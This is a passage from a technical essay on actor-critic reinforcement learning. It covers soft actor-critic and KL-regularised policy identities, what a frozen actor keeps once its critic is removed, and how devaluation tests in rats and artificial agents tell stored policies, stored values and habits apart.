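The target follows from maximising $\sum_a \pi(a|s)[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)]$ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, which requires $Q(s,a) - \alpha \log\pi(a|s)$ to be the same number for every action. Call it $c$. Then $\pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-c)/\alpha}$, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

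$$c = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The average of a constant is the constant itself, so $c$ is also the soft state value $V(s)$. The result is

$$\log \pi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}.$$

Each log-probability is a soft advantage divided by the temperature. For action values of 1.0 and 0.6 and a temperature of 0.2, the odds of pressing A rather than B are $e^{0.4/0.2} = e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent presses A 88 per cent of the time. The soft state value is 1.025, slightly more than the better food is worth, because it adds an entropy bonus of 0.073 to the average reward of 0.952.

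Action values of 11.0 and 10.6 produce exactly the same policy, because the soft state value rises to 11.025 and subtracting it removes the increase. Like the original two-lever agent, this actor doesn't retain the overall value of the state, but someone who knew both the policy and the temperature could work out that A is worth 0.4 more than B.

A state's level can still affect the actor's preferences elsewhere. Suppose one door leads to a room with levers worth 1.0 and 0.6, another leads to a room with levers worth 11.0 and 10.6, and walking through either door earns nothing. The action values at the doors differ by 10, and the log-odds of choosing the richer room are 50. The actor therefore stores the difference between the rooms in its preference at the doors, even though its lever probabilities are the same in both rooms.

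All these conversions depend on the temperature $\alpha$. Odds of 7.4 to 1 correspond to a difference in action value of 0.4 if $\alpha$ is 0.2, but 0.8 if $\alpha$ is 0.4. Multiplying both the rewards and the temperature by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so Haarnoja and colleagues could drop the temperature from their formulas and adjust the scale of the rewards instead.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

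The entropy bonus favours a policy that spreads its choices evenly. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use a more general form, in which the agent pays a penalty of $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between its policy and a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The same derivation then gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha},$$

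where $V$ and $Q$ now include the penalties instead of the bonuses. A reference policy that chooses all actions equally often brings back the earlier formula, apart from a constant.

When the reference policy is uneven, the trained policy alone can be misleading about which action has the higher value. If the reference policy presses A only 10 per cent of the time, an agent trained with action values of 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B presses A 45 per cent of the time, and so favours the worse lever. Relative to the reference policy, though, training has multiplied the probability of A by 4.5 and that of B by 0.61. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2, which at a temperature of 0.2 is again a difference of 0.4 in value. Reading values from such an actor therefore requires both the reference policy and the temperature.

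*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) proves that the log-ratio still equals the optimal advantage when actions have random consequences, and uses it to score the steps of trained language-model agents. But the reward for a single step can't be recovered from the two policies in that setting, because it also depends on the value of the current state and the average value of the next one.

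### Agents whose actor is also their critic

The identity removes much of the distinction between learning a policy and learning values. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it for one step in an environment without chance:

$$V(s) - \gamma V(s') = r(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s).$$

The optimal policy and its soft state values satisfy this equation for every action, including bad ones. It has also been proved that any policy and state values that satisfy it everywhere are optimal. An algorithm can therefore train both the policy and the values by shrinking the difference between the equation's two sides, using any recorded sequence of actions.

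In one version, Nachum and colleagues use a single network that outputs action values. A softmax of the outputs gives the policy, and $\alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q/\alpha}$ gives the state value. The same network is both actor and critic, and deleting one would delete the other. A frozen copy keeps the level of each state, since its outputs before the softmax would be 11.0 and 10.6 in a rich state and 1.0 and 0.6 in a poor one. This agent holds cached values in the full sense, though an observer who saw only its choices could not tell it from an actor that had lost the levels.

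Schulman and colleagues show that the learning rules match as well. They write the action value as $V + \alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and substitute it into the squared error that soft Q-learning, a value-learning algorithm, minimizes. If the agent samples its actions from its current policy, the average gradient of this error splits into a policy gradient and a gradient that fits the state value. When they trained agents on Atari games with each rule, the learning curves were almost identical in most games. They first had to adjust the rules, because the exact equivalence gives the state-value error a weight of 100 at their temperature of 0.01, which made both methods unstable. Their standard actor-critic algorithm uses a weight of 0.5.

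Many policy-gradient algorithms add the entropy bonus only for the current step, and Schulman and colleagues point out that this ignores how an action affects later entropy. If the actor has a separate preference for each action, its log-probabilities still match scaled differences in value where the gradient is zero, but those values are expected rewards under that policy, without the entropy bonus.

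### What a deterministic actor loses

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, describe an algorithm called DDPG whose actor holds even less. It suits tasks in which an action is a quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint. For each state the actor outputs a single action $\mu(s)$, and the algorithm improves it by following the slope of the critic's estimate:

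$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)\,\big].$$

Suppose the value of pushing a lever with force $a$ is $1 - (a-2)^2$. The slope is zero at the peak, where the force is 2, so the trained actor outputs 2. It would also output 2 if the value were $11 - 50(a-2)^2$, even though the peak value would be 11 instead of 1 and the same error in force would lose 50 times as much value. The actor therefore retains the best action, but not the value of the state or how much value other actions would lose.

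A soft actor-critic agent's policy would still reflect how much value an error loses on each lever. Its actor usually outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a spread, and the softmax of a quadratic value function is exactly Gaussian. At a temperature of 0.2, the standard deviation would be 0.32 for the forgiving lever and 0.045 for the strict one. But Haarnoja and colleagues found that a trained agent often gets more reward if it always takes the mean action. If developers deploy it that way, the weights that compute the spread may stay in the network but no longer affect the agent's actions.

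DDPG also shows that an actor can learn good behaviour from inaccurate value estimates, because the critic's estimate for the best action can be wrong and still steer the actor towards that action. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the critic's estimates after training with the returns the agents actually received. The estimates were accurate in simple tasks and less accurate in harder ones, but the agents still learned good policies there.

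An actor that follows the slope of a value function with several peaks can get stuck on a lower one. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) reports this problem for both soft actor-critic and TD3, a successor to DDPG, in simulated control tasks. Adding more actors to search for better actions improved the results. A deterministic actor therefore may not have learned even the action that its own critic rates highest.

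### From the policy back to the reward

Even a perfect match between policy and action values leaves open which rewards produced the values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take an optimal policy with an entropy bonus and assume that the temperature, the discount factor and the environment's transition probabilities $T$ are all known. They prove that for any choice of state values $v$ whatsoever, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values:

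$$f(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Counting unknowns explains the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing number for each state is its value.

The rat's lever task shows what this means for devaluation. In the original task, only collecting the pellet earns a reward, of 1. In a second version, the first press earns 1, collecting the pellet earns 0, and pressing again instead of collecting it earns −1. Every sequence of actions has the same total reward in both versions, so the optimal policy is the same too. In the second version, however, the pellet is already worthless and the agent presses for the sake of pressing, but nobody could tell this from its policy.

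Cao and colleagues also show how to resolve the ambiguity. If two agents face the same rewards but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their optimal policies together determine the rewards up to a constant. Getting the second policy takes another round of training. Moving a frozen actor to a new environment doesn't provide it, because the actor keeps using the probabilities that were optimal in the old environment.

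Without an entropy bonus, an agent's behaviour reveals much less about its reward. An optimal agent then only has to choose an action with the highest value, so a constant reward function would explain any behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that even with the bonus, behaviour in a single environment only partially identifies the reward.

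### How closely trained actors fit their critics

Soft actor-critic is the strongest case for saying that a deployed actor holds cached value. If the identity holds, the log-probabilities multiplied by the temperature are differences in long-run value, with no record of the outcome behind them. They match the stored advantages of the actor that Daw and colleagues modelled, apart from the temperature and a constant in each state. But the case depends on a known temperature, convergence and a policy flexible enough to match the softmax.

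Knowing the temperature is the easiest condition to meet, though developers have to record it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that soft actor-critic often learns it automatically during training, so someone who has only the actor may not know the final temperature.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy in the class available to the actor, but the proof assumes a finite number of actions and exact updates in every state. A real network trains on the states in its replay buffer, with no guarantee of a good fit elsewhere. A low temperature also slows convergence. At a temperature of 0.01, the two-lever agent's target gap is 40. By the formula for the average change, the agent would need about 180,000 presses to get a quarter of the way there and nearly six billion to get halfway. An actor frozen after any realistic amount of training would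 therefore still reflect how long it had trained, much like an agent with no entropy bonus.

With continuous actions, the actor usually can't match the softmax even in principle. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the actor as a tractable approximation to a distribution that is too hard to compute, fitted to a critic whose estimates may be noisy. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. The softmax has two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one, and the form of KL divergence that soft actor-critic uses favours covering one peak well. The trained actor might therefore almost never go right. Reading its log-probabilities as values would then make going right look much worse than going left, even though the critic rated both routes the same.

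Recent work suggests that actors also fall short of the best fit their form allows. In *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the fitting step on an easy case, matching one Gaussian to another. After 8,000 rounds of gradient descent, the fitted mean and spread still differed from the target's. Their algorithm first sets the actor's mean and spread to estimates of the softmax's, then refines them by gradient descent. It earned up to 30 per cent more reward than existing methods in simulated control tasks. That gain is only indirect evidence about the fit, since a policy can earn more reward without matching its critic's values more closely.

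*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) more cleanly separates errors in the value function from errors in fitting a policy to it, in agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The experiments used methods that finish training the value function before training the policy, so the values stay fixed while the policy learns, and varied the amount of data for each stage. Policy training was often the main limit on performance. The actor may therefore fail to learn much of what the critic has learned.

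An actor that fits its critic perfectly can still rank actions differently from their plain reward, because the values it matches include entropy bonuses. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) construct a task in which half of the possible first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the actions, in one narrow range, earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of the good state is about −0.6 and that of the bad state about −0.3, because an agent in the bad state can collect the entropy bonus for acting at random without reducing its reward. Soft actor-critic learned to go to the bad state. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, learned to go to the good one, as would an agent that compared plain expected rewards under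 the best policy. The soft actor-critic actor's preference followed from its objective rather than from a failure of training, so anyone who read its log-probabilities as estimates of reward alone would be misled.

Developers could avoid fitting errors by doing without an actor. *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that starts with a random action and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate, adding noise at each step. With enough small steps, the resulting actions follow the softmax of the critic's values exactly. The agent needs its critic to choose every action, so developers could not discard the critic after training.

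## Testing the two-lever agent after its critic is removed

Suppose the developers of the original two-lever agent stop training after 100 presses, when the agent presses lever A 92 per cent of the time. They delete the critic's estimate $V$, freeze the two action preferences and then reduce the value of food A from 1 to 0, leaving food B at 0.6. As in the experiments with rats, they count presses without delivering any food.

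Three other agents take the same test, each choosing with a softmax in which $\beta$ is 3. The first stores an action value for each lever. The second stores only habit strengths of the kind Miller and colleagues describe, which built up while a goal-directed system, since removed, made it press mostly A. The third plans, and it stores which food each lever produces separately from what each food is worth. Before the test, the developers set the planning agent's record of food A's worth to 0.

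| Agent | What it stores | $P(A)$ before | $P(A)$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient actor | Preferences of +1.2 and −1.2 | 92% | 92% |
| Action-value agent | Values of 1 and 0.6 | 77% | 77% |
| Repetition agent | Habit strengths of about 0.93 and 0.07 | 93% | 93% |
| Planning agent | Which lever gives which food, and each food's worth | 77% | 14% |

Only the planning agent presses A less. The other agents' percentages differ because of the length of training and the choice of $\beta$. An experimenter who sees only the presses in the standard test therefore cannot tell whether an agent relies on a cached policy, cached values or value-free repetition.

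### How news of the devaluation reaches a frozen policy

The planning agent changed its behaviour because the developers changed its record of the food's value. If they had left that record at 1, it would also have kept pressing A 77 per cent of the time, even though it plans.

A frozen agent's choice probabilities depend only on its weights and its current observation (or, if it has memory, everything it has observed so far). If the devaluation changes neither, the probabilities cannot change, whether the weights encode preferences, action values or a complete model of the levers and foods. The agent's insensitivity to devaluation is therefore not evidence of what it learned.

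The test is more informative with rats, because satiety or illness changes the animal itself. If the rat then refuses a pellet but still presses the lever, it has registered the pellet's lower value, but this doesn't affect its pressing. That inference fails if the treatment didn't work. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that deficient devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A frozen policy that receives no information about the devaluation is the extreme case, because the treatment has no effect on it.

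A planning agent may not change its behaviour even when it learns of a devaluation. Garrett et al. (2023) model an animal that sorts its experiences into groups, each with its own rules about what leads to what. If it assigns the devaluation to a different group from the lever training, it can plan correctly with the old information and keep pressing. The modelled animal has no habit system, but it still becomes insensitive to devaluation after long training, as rats do.

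A devaluation test can still be informative when the agent is frozen. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an agent that searches a few steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond. After 1 to 40 training sessions, they stopped all learning and tested the agent with and without changing the food's worth from 1 to −1 in the part that evaluates immediate outcomes. After 25 sessions, the devaluation reduced pressing at once. The reduction became smaller with more training, which Okitsu and Sakai attribute to the growing contribution of the cached value. The result could have gone either way because the devaluation changed only one of the two terms in the agent's calculation.

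### Putting the news in the observation

Developers can give a frozen policy an input that indicates food A's current value, without changing its weights. A reward signal fed to a recurrent agent, or an instruction to a language model, would also provide this kind of information. How the policy responds depends on the role that input played during training.

Suppose the actor's preference gap is $kw + c$, where $w$ is the displayed worth of food A, and $k$ and $c$ are weights that start at 0. If $w$ was 1 throughout training, every update changed $k$ and $c$ by the same amount, so each contributes 1.2 to a gap of 2.4. When the developers set $w$ to 0, the gap halves and $P(A)$ falls from 92 to 77 per cent. A lamp that had been on throughout training would have the same effect when it went out, so the fall does not by itself show that the agent is partly sensitive to devaluation. The developers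 should therefore run the test with an irrelevant input as well.

If an input did vary in training, the agent can pass the devaluation test without any record of the food. Suppose it trained both hungry, when food A was worth 1, and full, when food A was worth 0, with an input showing which state it was in. It learns to press lever A when hungry and lever B when full. If the developers freeze it and switch the input from hungry to full, it moves to lever B at once, without tasting anything. It passes the test, but it may have stored only two responses, one for each state of the input.

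A commenter on the essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* suggests that hunger could work like this in animals, as one more state variable in the policy they learn. The essay's author agrees that it could, but cites an experiment in which animals short of salt suddenly sought out salty water that they had previously disliked. They could not have learned this response by trial and error, because they had never been short of salt before.

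A test for artificial agents therefore needs outcome values that never occurred in training. Suppose food A's displayed value was 1, 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2 in training, and the developers then set it to 0. An actor with a separate pair of preferences for each displayed value has learned nothing about 0 and presses each lever half the time. An actor that has learned a gap of $6(w - 0.6)$ presses A about 3 per cent of the time. Testing a value between the trained ones, such as 0.3, would give weaker evidence, because a network can blend the responses it has learned for 0.2 and 0.4.

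An actor that passes this stricter test uses the displayed worth in a general way, but it doesn't necessarily plan. It can follow the rule $6(w - 0.6)$, which links an input to a lever, without representing that lever A produces food A.

### Changing the weights away from the levers

Training can also expose the agent to a change in a food's value. In the earlier version of the task where each lever leads to a magazine containing food, the agent can now choose whether to eat the food or leave it. Food A now makes the agent ill, so eating it is worth −1 and leaving it is worth 0. The developers unfreeze the actor and train it for a while at magazine A, with no levers present, and it learns to leave the food.

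If the actor has separate preferences for each state, this training doesn't change its lever preferences. When returned to the levers, it presses A 92 per cent of the time and then leaves the food uneaten, much as sated rats kept performing the first of two actions and cut back on the second. The action-value agent behaves the same way at first, because its value for pressing A changes only when it presses A. The planning agent can change its choice without more practice at the levers, because its model predicts that pressing A leads to food A, which it has now learned is bad.

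In a network, the lever state and the magazine state share weights, so training at the magazine may change the lever preferences as a side effect. A drop in pressing lever A could then come from this side effect or from a learned connection between the lever and its food. Developers can check by copying the original agent and making food B the bad one for the copy. If each agent presses less on the lever that delivers its bad food, the network's weights connect each lever with its own food. If both agents reduce their pressing of lever A by the same amount, the extra training has only disturbed the policy. Experimenters with rats have to use different animals for the two treatments, but here both agents start from identical weights.

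### What a retained critic changes

Keeping the critic makes a difference only if learning continues. Suppose the developers keep it, and food A is again merely worthless, with a value of 0. They place the agent at magazine A and have it eat ten times. Each meal moves the critic's value for the state with food A a fifth of the remaining distance to 0, so after ten meals the value has fallen from 1 to 0.11. The developers can read this number to confirm that the devaluation has taken effect.

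They then return the agent to the levers. A press makes the food appear, but they end the trial before the agent can eat, and the algorithm does not count the missing meal as a reward of 0. The critic still values the state with the levers at 0.97, its level at the end of training. The prediction error for pressing A is therefore

$$\delta = V(s') - V(s) = 0.11 - 0.97 = -0.86.$$

The agent's next press of A thus lowers its preference for A, although it has eaten nothing since it came back. This happens only if the food appears, because in a strict extinction test both levers would lead to the same empty magazine and the critic would not value one above the other.

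The actor responds slowly despite the large error. Its update multiplies $\delta$ by $1-\pi(A)$, which is only 0.08, so the first press narrows the preference gap from 2.40 to 2.37. The critic's value for the lever state also falls with each press of A, which makes later errors smaller. By the average-change formula, the agent needs about 80 presses to become indifferent between the levers. An action-value agent that learned from the same critic would come to prefer B much sooner. With a learning rate of 0.2, three presses of A would lower its value for A from 1 to 0.56, below the 0.6 it stores for B.

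The comparison isolates what the critic contributes:

| Condition at the levers | What happens to the preference for A |
|---|---|
| Weights frozen, critic kept or deleted | No change |
| Learning on, critic kept, no meals of the worthless food | Keeps growing |
| Learning on, critic kept, ten meals of the worthless food | Indifferent after about 80 presses |
| Learning on by REINFORCE, critic deleted, ten meals | No change unless the agent eats after pressing |

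In the last condition every trial ends without a reward, so every return and every update is 0. If the agent could eat, REINFORCE would make it indifferent between the levers in about 65 presses, but it would have to eat the worthless food after every press of A. The agent's only value estimate is the volatile one that Fox and Loewenstein describe, which, unlike the deleted critic, cannot carry information from a meal in one episode to a lever press in another.

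### Tests that separate stored policy, stored value and repetition

Other tests can distinguish the agents that the standard test does not. The table gives each agent's predicted percentage of presses on the lever named in the first column.

| Test | Policy-gradient actor | Action-value agent | Repetition agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, after 20 presses of B alone for no food | 92 → 92 | 77 → 95 | 93 → 53 |
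| C (worth 0.6, learned beside 0.1) against E (worth 0.8, learned beside 0.7) | 71 | 35 | 67 |
| A, after long further training with both foods worth 1 | 92 → 92 | 77 → 50 | 83 → 93 |

The planning agent makes the same predictions as the action-value agent, because it compares the same values. Devaluation separates those two.

**Training with lever B alone.** The developers remove lever A and let the agent press B 20 times with learning on but no food. They then put A back, turn learning off and count the agent's choices. While B is the only lever, the softmax gives it a probability of 1. The term $d(B) - \pi(B)$ in the actor's update is therefore 0, so the preferences stay the same whatever the prediction error. The action-value agent lowers its value for B from 0.6 almost to 0. The repetition agent's habit strength for B rises from 0.07 to 0.89 at a learning rate of 0.1, because its update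 depends on presses and not on food. Its habit strength for A stays at 0.93 because A was not available.

Withholding the food is important because if B still delivered its usual food, the action-value agent would already have the right value and, like the actor, wouldn't change. The softmax must also run only over the levers that are present. If the developers disconnect lever A but the algorithm still assigns it a probability of 92 per cent, the forced presses of B will produce a gradient.

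Some actor-critic models use an older rule that adds $\delta$ to the preference for the chosen action without multiplying by $1-\pi$. For example, the model in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) raises the chosen action's weight by the learning rate times the prediction error and then rescales it. An actor with the older rule does learn from one-lever trials. If the same critic covered both kinds of trial, even 20 presses of B for its usual food would lower the preference for B by about 0.36 before any rescaling, because 0.6 is less than the critic's prediction of 0.97. If forced presses change later choices, the experimenter can therefore rule out the softmax gradient rule, but not every actor.

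**Levers learned in separate pairs.** *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) describes a task in which learners of absolute and relative value have the same preferences during training but different ones afterwards. In terms of levers, C gives a reward with probability 0.6 and is paired with D, which gives one with probability 0.1. In a separate pair, E gives a reward with probability 0.8 and F with probability 0.7. After training on both pairs, the agent chooses between C and E for the first time. An agent that stores absolute values prefers E. An agent that stores how much better each lever was than the other lever in its pair prefers C, the worse lever, as the study's human participants did.

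The policy-gradient actor also prefers C. After 100 presses on each pair, the average update gives a preference gap of 2.7 between C and D but only 0.9 between E and F. The preferences in each pair add up to 0, so when C and E are paired, C starts at +1.3 and E at +0.5. The actor with stored advantages, which Daw and colleagues modelled, would choose almost evenly between them. Once it usually chooses the better lever in each original pair, the advantages of C and E are both near 0, and with $\beta = 3$ it presses C about 54 per cent of the time.

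Klein and colleagues argue that a policy-gradient learner would have to learn a new policy for the new pair, and so could not explain a systematic preference. That is correct if the actor stores separate preferences for each pair it has seen. An actor that stores one preference per lever would use those same preferences in the new pair, but the result would depend on their starting values. Adding 100 to the preferences for both E and F would not change any choice during training, but would make the agent choose E over C nearly every time. The prediction of 71 per cent assumes that all four preferences started at 0.

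Only the first choice in the new pair counts, because the agent starts to learn about the pair from the result of that choice. The design also has to control for repetition. C is easier to tell from D than E is from F, so an agent choosing by value with $\beta = 3$ presses C 82 per cent of the time during training and E only 57 per cent, which gives C the greater habit strength. To check for this, Klein and colleagues tested whether the frequency of earlier choices predicted the first choice in the new pair. A more direct check would be to add trials with only lever E until its habit strength matches C's. This would bring the repetition agent to about 50 per cent and leave the softmax actor at 71.

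This is also the only one of the three designs that works on an already frozen policy, if the policy's training included levers that never appeared together. The other two require turning learning back on.

**Training after the advantages reach zero.** In ordinary training, the advantage of pressing A approaches 0 but never reaches it, because the agent still presses B occasionally. The developers can remove the difference in worth between the two foods by raising food B's worth to 1, the same as food A's. The actor's preference gap then stops changing on average, and once the critic's estimate reaches 1, the prediction error after every press is 0. The actor keeps pressing A 92 per cent of the time, although A is no longer better. The action-value agent raises its value for B to 1 and becomes indifferent between the levers.

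A repetition agent whose habit is still forming continues to strengthen it. With a learning rate of 0.01, 100 presses at the actor's rate of 92 per cent for A give habit strengths of about 0.58 for A and 0.05 for B, and the agent presses A 83 per cent of the time. After another 1,000 presses, it presses A close to 93 per cent of the time, whatever the foods are worth. Miller and colleagues include the strengthening of habits with overtraining among the classic findings their model reproduces. If pressing becomes more frequent while the advantages are 0, a plain policy-gradient rule cannot be the cause.

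With an entropy bonus, the prediction for the actor changes. The soft actor-critic update moves the gap between the actor's preferences for the two levers towards the difference in their values divided by the temperature. That difference is now 0, so the actor would end up indifferent, like the action-value agent. A persistent preference between equal foods would therefore suggest an actor whose updates have no such target.

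### Sensitivity without tree search

The planning agent passed the devaluation test, but an agent can pass it without searching through future events. One way is to store a successor representation, which is a forecast of the states the agent will visit. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it for a state $s$, an action $a$ and a possible future state $\tilde{s}$ as

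$$M(s,a,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}]\;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in $\tilde{s}$ and 0 otherwise, so $M$ is the expected number of future visits to $\tilde{s}$, with later visits discounted. The agent also stores the reward $R(\tilde{s})$ for each state. It computes an action value by multiplying the two and adding up:

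$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M(s,a,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s}).$$

The two-lever example ignores discounting and treats eating each food as a state. The agent predicts one visit to "eating food A" and none to "eating food B" after pressing A, and the reverse after pressing B. With rewards of 1 and 0.6, the action values are 1 and 0.6. When food A becomes worthless and $R$ for eating it drops to 0, the value of pressing A is 0 at the next choice. With $\beta = 3$, $P(A)$ falls from 77 to 14 per cent, exactly as it does for the planning agent. The agent has cached which outcome each lever leads to. Like the other agents, it would keep pressing A if the developers froze its stored rewards before the devaluation.

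The successor agent and the planning agent respond differently when the developers change which food each lever leads to. Suppose the foods are again worth 1 and 0.6, but the developers exchange the contents of the two magazines. They place the agent at each magazine, without the levers, until it has learned what is there. The planning agent follows the path from lever A to magazine A, finds food B there and now favours lever B, so $P(A)$ drops to 23 per cent. The successor agent still predicts food A after pressing lever A, so its $P(A)$ stays at 77 per cent. It learns $M$ by bootstrapping, as a critic learns values, so the new contents of a magazine affect the prediction for a lever only after the agent has pressed that lever again. Daw and colleagues pointed out this limitation and noted that modern experiments had tested such changes little compared with changes in the value of food.

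The successor representation can also give wrong values after a devaluation, because it predicts outcomes under the agent's old policy. Suppose one door leads to the room with the two levers, and another leads to a food worth 0.3. In the room, the agent has learned to press A 77 per cent of the time. When food A becomes worthless, the stored forecast for the first door is still 0.77 of food A and 0.23 of food B, which is now worth 0.14 in total. The agent therefore favours the second door. A planning agent would value the first door at up to 0.6, because it could press B once inside. Carvalho and colleagues describe the values computed just after a change in reward as a good first guess, which improves as the policy adapts.

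The behavior of the salt-deprived animals can be explained in the same two ways. The commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* thinks they imagine the salty water and how it would feel, which is a form of planning. The essay favors a simpler mechanism that learns a separate value function for each kind of reward, such as food, water and salt, and adds them up with weights set by the body's current needs. For a fixed policy, this sum is the exact value of the combined reward, so a change in need changes the values immediately, without a search. Because each value function is a cache, this mechanism would fail the test with the exchanged magazines. Salt deprivation changes the value of an outcome but not the route to it, so the experiment cannot distinguish this mechanism from planning.

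## Rats, mice and people: separating stored preferences from stored values

Developers can delete an artificial agent's critic and know exactly what is left, but researchers do not know for certain which part of a rat's brain is the critic, or whether it has one. They can instead briefly silence a brain region, or block learning there, and see what the rat can still do. They can also record the signals that may train an animal's behaviour, or ask people to choose between options they learned about separately.

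### The actor and critic in the striatum

*Tamping Ramping* notes that the actor-critic algorithm has been particularly prominent in models of learning in the brain. Researchers have looked for an actor and a critic mainly in the striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. The activity of many of these neurons resembles the prediction error $\delta$. A common proposal places the critic in the ventral (lower) striatum and the actor in the dorsal (upper) striatum.

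Some evidence suggests that the ventral part helps train the dorsal part. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes an experiment by Willuhn and colleagues, who measured dopamine in rats over three weeks of experience with cocaine. Cues associated with the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, but only after long training in the dorsolateral striatum. When the researchers damaged the ventral striatum on one side of the brain, the dorsolateral response did not develop on that side. The dorsal signal therefore depends on the ventral striatum, although this doesn't show that the ventral striatum stores values.

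A rival proposal, by Houk and colleagues, divides the roles between two kinds of tissue. *Morphological elucidation of basal ganglia circuits contributing reward prediction* explains that the actor in this model is the matrix, the tissue that surrounds small patches called striosomes. The patches would be the critic. According to *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, patch neurons directly inhibit dopamine neurons, which would let them subtract the expected reward from the reward received. If this proposal is right, a drug that silences part of the dorsal striatum would silence parts of both the actor and the critic.

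### Silencing a region or stopping it from learning

In *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007) used two drugs to test the division between ventral and dorsal striatum. Muscimol temporarily stops neurons from firing, which is roughly like removing part of an agent. AP-5 lets neurons fire but temporarily blocks one of the main ways their connections change, which is closer to freezing that part's weights.

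Hungry rats ran down a Y-shaped maze towards two boxes of scented sand. When a rat entered the box that smelled of cocoa, the experimenter dropped half a piece of breakfast cereal into it. Entering the box that smelled of cumin brought no food. The boxes swapped sides at random, so the rats had to follow the smell. After a wrong choice, the experimenter moved the rat to the cocoa box and let it eat there. The rats had 20 trials a day for three days of training, then a 20-trial test on the fourth day. Some rats received a drug before each training session but not before the test, while others received it only before the test.

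| Drug and timing | Ventral striatum | Dorsal striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Muscimol during training | Still impaired at the drug-free test | 54% correct on day 3, 83% at the drug-free test |
| AP-5 during training | Still impaired at the drug-free test | No significant impairment |
| Muscimol at the test only | Mild impairment | Mild impairment |
| AP-5 at the test only | No impairment | Not reported |

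The results for the ventral striatum partly fit a critic. Rats that could not use or change this region during training did not learn the task properly, but AP-5 at the test did no harm because the rats had already learned. However, silencing the region at the test made the rats slightly worse. This should not have happened if the region were only a critic, since deleting an artificial agent's critic leaves its choices unchanged.

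The effect of AP-5 during training is also surprising if the ventral striatum is only a critic. Food followed the choice almost immediately, and in so short a task an actor can learn even if its critic's estimate stays at 0, because a constant baseline cancels out on average. Blocking changes in the critic might slow learning but would not necessarily prevent it. The lasting impairment therefore suggests that the ventral striatum may store more than a baseline.

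The dorsal results fit an actor less well. Rats with a silenced dorsal striatum chose almost at random throughout training, as expected if they had lost their actor. But an actor that was silent during training should have learned nothing, and these rats chose well as soon as the drug was gone. They were correct on 87 per cent of the first five test trials, the same as the control rats, so they had not simply learned the task during the test. Another group received muscimol before all four sessions and reached 79 per cent in a fifth session without it. AP-5 in the dorsal striatum did not significantly impair learning either.

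Atallah and colleagues concluded that the dorsal striatum carries out the choice but does not learn it. They called the ventral striatum a "director", which learns what the task requires and guides the dorsal striatum without training it. In their account, dopamine neurons act as the critic.

They also checked whether the rats had merely learned to associate the smell of cocoa with food and then approached the smell. They placed new rats directly in the scented boxes, with or without food, so the rats learned about the smells without having to choose. One group later stayed longer in the cocoa box than in the cumin box, so this training did teach rats which smell meant food. But when a separate group with the same training first had to choose in the maze, those rats entered the cocoa box only 55 per cent of the time, not significantly better than chance. The drugged rats had therefore probably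 stored more than a value for each smell during their training.

The rats could still have stored either a preference for entering the cocoa box or knowledge that entering it led to cereal. Atallah and colleagues did not devalue the cereal, and they left open whether the rats' choices were goal-directed or habitual. They could have tested this by feeding the rats cereal until they were full before the fourth session, then running the session without food. The result would also bear on how the director works. Atallah and colleagues suggest that the ventral striatum may act through the orbitofrontal cortex, which keeps track of the rewards available in a task. A rat choosing this way might respond immediately to a change in the cereal's worth.

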